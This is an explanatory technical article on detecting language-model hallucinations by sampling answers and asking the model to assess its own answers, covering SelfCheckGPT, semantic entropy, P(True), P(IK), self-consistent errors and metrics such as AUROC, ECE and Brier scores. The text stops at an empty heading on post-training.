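# Detecting hallucinations by sampling a language model and asking it to assess itself

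## The detection task and how detectors are scored

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. They write fluently on almost any subject, including subjects their training barely covered, and some of what they write is wrong. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in what the model learned or was given. Hallucinations are hard to spot because of this fluency. An invented court case, for example, reads much like a real one.

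Looking up a claim can reveal a hallucination, but this takes time and a trusted source, which is often unavailable. Researchers have therefore developed checks that use only the model. Some checks sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree, while others ask the model how likely an answer is to be right. Both kinds give each answer a number, and anyone who relies on that number needs to know what it measures and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

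### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Later it also came to cover false claims about the world. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish the two senses. Naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia is a factuality hallucination. Answering a request for an Arabic translation with an English remark about plastic waste is a faithfulness hallucination, because the output departs from the user's instructions.

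The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses a still wider definition of hallucination, which includes even correct statements if no training example supports them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a much narrower one that covers only errors delivered without suitable qualification, so a wrong answer with an honest hedge would not count.

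The definition of hallucination affects every score a detector gets, because someone has to mark the test answers as true or false. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that a fictional character has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark that as a hallucination, but a trivia researcher would not. Most experiments on self-checking avoid this problem by using short questions with an answer key, so "hallucination" in their results usually just means "wrong answer".

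### Uncertainty is measurable, truth is not

Without an outside source, a check can only measure the model's uncertainty, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. This is useful because many false answers are arbitrary. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Sometimes it gave the right variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes it gave G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. They state that their method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, because the model will repeat the same falsehood each time. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample is called a self-consistent error.

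In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) put questions from three trivia-style datasets to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three times each, and kept the questions that a model got wrong every time. They separated repeated errors, where one wrong answer dominated, from errors that varied. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, but he plays football. Disagreement between samples distinguished the varying errors from correct answers with scores of 0.80 to 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the repeated errors, the scores were 0.34 to 0.55.

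Part of that gap results from the method, as the authors acknowledge, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to score them. When they instead measured the spread of the answers by word overlap or similarity of meaning, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but stayed positive for every model and dataset. Repeated errors made up 16 to 30% of the failures of one model, Dream, and 59 to 77% for the other three. Some errors that looked stable across three samples might have varied with more.

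### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer drawn this way is called a sample, and two samples from the same prompt can differ.

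Temperature controls how random each token choice is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature nears zero, the model picks the most probable token every time, so ten samples are identical and their agreement is uninformative. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues drew the samples for their check at a temperature of 1 and the answer to be judged at 0.1. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, likewise compared a main answer generated at zero with samples drawn at 1.

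Users of commercial models cannot always copy these settings. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*. According to the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally accept no sampling settings; GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when the user switches reasoning off. Users can still send the same question ten times, but the provider decides how random the answers are.

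### What each check needs from the model

Detection methods differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method uses only the text the model generates. A grey-box method also uses the model's token probabilities, and a white-box method uses its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to a prediction.

| Check | How it works | What it needs | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
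| SelfCheckGPT | compares each sentence of an answer with other samples | text of several answers | black-box |
| Verbalized confidence | the model writes out a confidence level, such as "80%" | text of one reply | black-box |
| Semantic entropy from cluster counts | groups samples by meaning and measures the spread over groups | text of several answers | black-box |
| Semantic entropy, standard form | the same, but weights each sample by its probability | several answers and their token probabilities | grey-box |
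| P(True) | reads off the probability that the model gives to a proposed answer being correct | normally, token probabilities | grey-box |
| P(IK), "I know" | predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, before it proposes an answer | further training on questions with known answers | white-box |

P(True) is normally computed from token probabilities, but a user without them can ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies. P(IK) requires the most access to the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced both measures in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They computed P(IK) by adding an output layer and training the model to predict its own success rate, which a user cannot do through a provider's interface alone.

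Grey-box access is also less common than one might expect. In another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The same user did get token probabilities from GPT-5.1.

The loss may not be large. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol. On Llama-3.2-3B, the grey-box methods averaged 0.665, the black-box methods 0.661 and the white-box methods 0.659, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But on Qwen3-8B, the black-box methods fell behind, averaging 0.606 against about 0.65 for the others. The choice of method within a family mattered more. Two white-box detectors on the Llama model scored 0.755 and 0.567.

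### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states 90% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence is too high by 30 percentage points. If it had stated 60% each time, its confidence would have matched its accuracy, but a reader still couldn't tell which four answers were wrong, because the stated confidence would be the same for all ten.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Here are both versions of the example, and a model that writes "90%" after the six right answers and "80%" after the four wrong ones.

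| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the right ones, 80% on the wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts answers by confidence into groups (usually ten), takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Some papers use groups of equal width, such as 80 to 90%, and others, including Kadavath and colleagues, put the same number of answers in each group, so values from different papers may not be comparable. The greater weakness, shown in the table's second row, is that a detector can push its ECE towards zero by predicting the average accuracy for every answer, as *Calibration as a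 First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes calibration methods that lowered confidence across all questions alike. This moved overall confidence closer to actual accuracy, so their ECE was competitive, but they remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the table's first row, six answers contribute 0.01 each and four contribute 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. The score rewards both calibration and discrimination. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it can be split into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling right answers from wrong ones (the "resolution"), plus a term that depends only on how often the model is right.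 For the first row these are 0.09, 0 and 0.24. The 60% model avoids the 0.09 penalty and scores 0.24, which is barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by always writing "50%". On a test where the model gets 95% right, however, a constant "95%" would score under 0.05 with no discrimination. Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are therefore a poor basis for comparing detectors.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random correct answer as more reliable than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Ties earn half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. For example, six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. A detector that gives every answer the same confidence ties on all of them, so it earns 12 out of 24,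 or 0.5. Some papers score the risk of hallucination instead of confidence and measure how often false answers get the higher score, but the resulting AUROC means the same thing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The model in the last row of the table has the worst ECE of the three but a perfect AUROC, and a few labelled answers would be enough to correct its confidence scores without changing their order. That correction can't help the model that writes "60%" every time, because its scores are all the same. Since only order matters, AUROC also suits these checks better than ECE does. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and that the share of samples that agree comes in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples drawn.

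### From a score to a decision

To use a detector, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every answer whose score falls on the wrong side of it. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are false, a threshold might flag 70 of the false answers and 180 of the true ones.

The detector has then flagged 250 answers, of which 28% are false. This share is the precision. The recall is the share of all false answers that the detector caught, here 70%. Of the 750 unflagged answers, 30 are false, or 4%. Keeping only the unflagged answers therefore lowers the error rate from 10% to 4%, but it also discards one in five true answers.

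These results depend on how common false answers are. If the detector still catches 70% of false answers and flags 20% of true ones, but only 20 of the 1,000 answers are false, it flags 14 false answers and 196 true ones, and precision drops to about 7%. With 500 false answers, precision would be 78%, but 27% of the unflagged answers would be false. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models check bibliographic references, shows the effect on real tools. With 2% of the entries false, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags were correct.

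Researchers who do not want to commit to one threshold often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR or AUPRC), which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The chance level is the share of positives, the class that the detector is looking for, because that share of random flags will be correct on average. In the test data of Manakul and colleagues, 73% of the sentences contained errors, so a random detector of errors scores 73 out of 100 and a random detector of accurate sentences scores 27. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) includes a detector with an area of 73%, which is below chance because 76.5% of the answers were hallucinations. Its AUROC was 0.37, also below the chance level, which is 0.5 for that measure.

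Related measures track how accurate the remaining answers are as one discards those the detector rates most doubtful. Farquhar and colleagues average this accuracy over all cut-offs and call the result AURAC. It is easy to interpret, but it rises with the model's overall accuracy as well as with the detector's quality.

Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with 25% wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the errors to 5%, a user would have to discard 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share discarded was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The exact figures depend on how the simulation distributes confidence scores, but they give a fair idea of how useful a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 is.

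AUROC does not show where to set the threshold. Choosing one requires answers that a person or a trusted grader has marked right or wrong, and these should come from the intended use. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds on 500 labelled answers to reach a given recall, then applied them to 1,000 trivia questions. They measured how far the actual recall was from the target, averaged over all targets. For P(True) on the model Llama-3-8B, the average error was 3.5 percentage points when the labelled answers came from the same trivia set, 8.7 points when they came from another set of factual questions, and 25.5 points when they came from school mathematics. The error for semantic entropy rose less, from 3.5 to 7.3 points. Verbalized confidence was off by 17 points even when the labelled answers came from the same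 trivia set.

The number of false answers in the labelled set also affects how precisely recall can be measured. If 10% of a model's answers are false, 500 labelled answers contain about 50 false ones, and a recall of 70% measured on those 50 has a margin of error of about 13 points.

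## Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both rely on a model's tendency to give different answers across samples when it is guessing. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so repeated samples will name different ones.

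### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT scores an answer sentence by sentence. The user generates a main answer, then sends the same prompt N more times to get N samples. A comparison method checks each sentence of the main answer against each sample, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. In most versions the score runs from 0, for a sentence that agrees with every sample, to 1, for a sentence that agrees with none. A passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

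Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods. BERTScore uses a small language model to measure how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. The question-answering version generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and counts how often a sample leads to a different answer than the main text. The n-gram version counts words over all the samples and finds the rarest one in the sentence, since a name or date that rarely recurs is probably made up.

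The entailment version uses a classifier trained to recognise entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Given a sample and a sentence, the classifier produces a raw score *a* for contradiction and a raw score *b* for entailment. The method converts these to a probability and averages it over the N samples:

P(contradict) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

score = [P₁(contradict) + P₂(contradict) + … + P_N(contradict)] / N

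The classifier also has a "neutral" option for texts that neither support nor contradict each other, but the formula ignores it.

The prompt version gives the comparison to a language model. The model reads one sample as context, then the sentence, and answers whether the context supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, No as 1, and any other reply (N/A) as 0.5. If *x*ₙ is the value for sample *n*, then

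score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*_N) / N

For example, the verdicts Yes, No, No, N/A and No give (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.7. A "No" can mean that the sample leaves out what the sentence says rather than contradicts it, so a true detail in the main answer also gets a high score if the samples don't mention it.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on GPT-3, then one of the strongest models. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and the researchers drew 20 samples for each article. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the articles and found major errors in 40% and minor errors in another 33%. The results therefore come from a model that made errors in most of its sentences.

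The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100. In the harder test, the detector had to find only the sentences with major errors, and the researchers left out articles that GPT-3 had entirely invented.

| Method | All sentences with errors | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 29.72 |
| GPT-3's probability for the sentence's least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 |
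| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 |
| N-gram (single words) | 85.63 | 41.04 |
| Entailment | 92.50 | 45.17 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 |

The prompt version did best on both tests, ahead even of GPT-3's own token probabilities. But it takes a lot of computation. With 20 samples, an average article of eight sentences required 160 yes-or-no queries. Four samples worked nearly as well. The correlation between the method's scores for whole articles and the annotators' scores was 76.47 out of 100 with four samples and 78.32 with 20. The entailment version needs even less computation because its classifier is much smaller than a chatbot.

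The researchers also replaced the twenty samples with the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article. The score barely changed on the full test (93.59), but it rose from 53.19 to 65.26 on the harder test, where GPT-3 had mixed true and false sentences.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy suits short answers to questions. The main difficulty in measuring uncertainty over such answers is that a model can word one answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Over these three strings it is 0.94, which suggests the model is very unsure. Merging the two answers that mean Paris lowers it to 0.33.

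The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Compare each new answer with one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group; if it matches no group, it starts its own.
3. Find the probability *p* of each group and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The entailment test has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own does not entail that Paris is the capital of France. In the standard form, a group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups sum to one. The black-box form uses each group's share of the samples instead.

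Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the four minority answers all differed from each other, the entropy would be 1.23, even though the most common answer would still make up 60% of the samples. The entropy reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all ten answers differ and is 0 when all ten are identical, whether they are true or false.

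The grouping step makes some mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked it by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where it was too strict. A model sometimes gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The classifier put these in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer.

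Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions per dataset and withheld the background passages that come with some of them, since the models made too few mistakes with the passages in view. GPT-4 marked the answers right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was:

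| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy kept its advantage across model families and sizes, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81. The black-box form did about as well as the standard one. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so semantic entropy's lead over it may be smaller on today's models.

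Long answers are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person can cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each text into claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. The original model then answered every question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the six questions. They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. The method had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. After the most doubtful 20% of claims were discarded, however, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest. The method's weak point was the questions, some of which missed the obvious content of the claim.

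Semantic entropy is meant to detect only arbitrary errors, but these tests counted every wrong answer, including errors that a model had learned from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. For a user who wants to catch any false answer, the score of 0.79 applies without adjustment.

### Errors that every sample repeats

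In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. As model size increased, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

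Tan and colleagues then measured how well detectors separate each kind of error from correct answers, using four models and two datasets of trivia and science questions. These are the ranges of AUROC:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
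| Classifier on internal activations, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

As in the experiment by Darshan and colleagues, semantic entropy collapses largely because the errors were selected by agreement. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of exactly 0 and one in five correct answers has an entropy above 0, the other four in five tie with the errors and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.40. Selecting by agreement similarly raises the high scores on inconsistent errors. The finding about frequency is more informative, because the definition doesn't require self-consistent errors to persist as models grow. The drops for P(True) and the classifier are also informative, since neither measures whether samples agree. They suggest that these errors resemble correct answers in other ways too.

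On hard questions, agreement between samples can be nearly useless as a sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 40 of its 50 samples agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its error rate fell from 48% to 36% when at least 40 samples agreed. Across all the models and tests, the correlation between agreement and correctness was modest, at 0.20 to 0.59. Participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but a small rerun with known versions also found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the mini model and no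 more accurate.

Newer models that reason before answering may be more likely to repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same question matched each other more often with reasoning on.

A sampling check may also work well on one subject but miss most errors on another. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions in different ways, for example with the options in another order. The models' accuracy was similar on two benchmarks, but their errors were very different. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the errors were mostly unstable, and over half of the questions got different answers under different prompts. On TruthfulQA,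 a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when the models were wrong, they mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detection methods detect whether answers are consistent rather than whether they are correct.

They also give a medical example of why the missed errors matter, using a question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the order of the options changed, which might at least make a doctor suspicious. Another always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

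A model can also repeat a wrong answer to a question that it is able to answer correctly, so bad training data does not explain all such errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the new wrong answers. They set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the wrong answers were above this threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Both semantic entropy and token probabilities missed some of them. When the researchers compared three ways of withholding uncertain answers, the one based on the diversity of samples let the most errors through. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), again found confident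 errors of this kind in 9 to 43% of cases.

Resampling the same prompt is unlikely to expose these errors, because the prompt still contains the preamble that caused them. Asking the question without the preamble would have exposed them, since the researchers had chosen questions that the model answered correctly that way. Rewording the question for some of the samples is therefore worthwhile, although it does not help with errors that appear under every wording, such as the tetracycline answer.

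In long texts, an early error can also hide later ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models and compared the first fabrication in a run with those that directly followed it. The later fabrications were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower. Once a model has written something false, it treats it as context and continues confidently. This is a concern for the biography method of Farquhar and colleagues, which includes the preceding text in each prompt. SelfCheckGPT may be less vulnerable because it generates every sample from the beginning.

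### Checking with a second model

If a model repeats its own mistakes, one remedy is to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama did not necessarily answer the rest correctly, but a check can catch an error as long as the second model disagrees or its answers vary.

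The simplest way to use a second model is to sample answers from both models and check whether they match, which requires only the text of the answers. Tan and colleagues considered this too slow for real-time use, because existing versions require 10 to 20 extra generations per question. Instead, they had the second model read the first model's answer, and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations to predict whether the answer was right. They combined this prediction with one from a similar classifier trained on the first model's activations. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the classifiers were trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they were trained and tested on different ones. The method needs labelled answers and access to the second model's activations, so the user must be able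 to run that model.

The choice of second model made a clear difference. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the first model's classifier alone scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a second model gave these results:

| Second model | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.879 |

A larger model from another family worked best. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave no weight at all to the first model's own activations.

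Some ways of using a second model work badly. Manakul and colleagues tried scoring GPT-3's sentences by the token probabilities that another model, LLaMA-30B, assigned them. The best version scored 80.92, below the 87.51 from GPT-3's own probabilities. They explain that models have different writing styles, so a true sentence can look improbable to another model just because of its wording. Comparing answers by meaning avoids this problem, but a second model that knows less than the first will often cause false alarms by disagreeing with correct answers.

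Two models from different companies are not fully independent either. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and two of three Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than chance predicts, even after allowing for how often each model chose each option. The 9.6% figure comes from a single pair of models, and other pairs may share more of their errors.

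## Asking the model whether it is right: P(True) and P(IK)

A user can ask the model whether an answer is correct instead of comparing samples. This approach began with a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They worked mainly with base models of up to 52 billion parameters, which had only learned to predict text. Most chatbots are post-trained, meaning that developers have trained them further to follow instructions and please users. Post-training changes how confident a model is, so not all of the 2022 results apply to these models.

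### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues first tested calibration by giving the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and reading off the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

The lettered format helps because each option is a single token, so the model does not split its probability between different wordings of one answer.

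Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not fix the problem. Choosing "none of the above" requires a model to judge whether each answer is correct, as a hallucination check does, rather than only compare the answers with each other.

True-or-false questions worked better. The researchers showed the model a question with either the correct answer or a random wrong option and asked whether that answer was true. The largest model was again well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

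### How to compute P(True)

P(True) applies the true-or-false question to the model's own answers:

1. Ask the question and sample an answer.
2. Write a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". End the prompt where the letter should come.
3. Read the probability of "(A)". If other tokens take up some of the probability, rescale the two letters to sum to one. For example, 0.60 for "(A)" and 0.20 for "(B)" give a P(True) of 0.75.

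Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people, probably because a model's wrong answers tend to be ones it rates as plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging.

P(True) depends on the prompt. With a fixed prompt containing six handwritten examples, it was usually close to 50%, so it could not be read as a literal probability, although right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Using 20 examples from the same task instead improved calibration more than AUROC. The extra examples are therefore most useful when the percentage itself matters, and less useful when P(True) is only used to rank answers.

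Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". Seeing the alternatives clearly improved P(True) on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less on maths word problems and programming, where answers are long.

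The researchers then kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5. These were more accurate than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

### How to train P(IK)

P(IK) does not require a proposed answer, so a system could use it to decide whether to look something up first.

To create the training data, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, the data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question would be 20/30, or 0.67. They then trained the whole model, including the output layer added for P(IK), to predict the labels from the question.

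The share of correct answers does not always measure knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks at random, an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans.

The table shows the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither version trained on the maths word problems.

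| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Predicting a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration on new tasks was often poor. On LAMBADA, the version trained on trivia gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on four tasks raised the AUROC on maths word problems, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. P(IK) is therefore best trained on questions similar to those it will be used on.

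P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information in the prompt, even though the training questions came without source texts. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) the most, but incorrect hints also raised it. A high P(IK) may therefore mean only that the prompt contains a document that seems to answer the question, even if that document is wrong.

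### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

P(IK) could work without any self-knowledge. Some questions are hard for every model, so a model could predict many of its own failures just by recognising obscure topics. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
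|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the set of questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the higher average to the same set, so P(IK) must contain some information about the particular model. But the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points.

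The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted model A's successes equally well (0.863).

Newer models show little self-knowledge either. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both already post-trained, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Given only the question, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A more knowledgeable model may therefore be better at checking an answer than the model that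 wrote it.

A small advantage may be hard to see in such tests because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. They trained classifiers to predict a model's success from either its own internal activations or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, its own activations predicted success better for all three models on all three factual datasets, but not in maths. This is probably because recall depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem can be judged from any model's activations.

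Even for facts, the advantage closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. The differences Ashuach and colleagues report imply an AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on all questions. These classifiers evidently rely mostly on how hard a question is for models in general.

A different problem for classifiers that see the answer is that they can track the model's opinion of it instead of its correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where a model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one, and found that signals meant to track correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. The model's opinion usually matches the truth, but not in the cases that are most important for a hallucination check to catch.

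If most of the signal is shared between models, a record of past performance may be worth more than self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on graded answers from eight models, and compared it with P(True) on exam questions:

| Model whose answers were judged | P(True): AUROC | P(True): ECE | Trained judge: AUROC | Trained judge: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.890 | 0.023 |
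| Gemma3-27B | 0.707 | 0.197 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

The trained judge was better on every measure, but it needed thousands of graded answers. P(True) needs none.

### What post-training does to confidence

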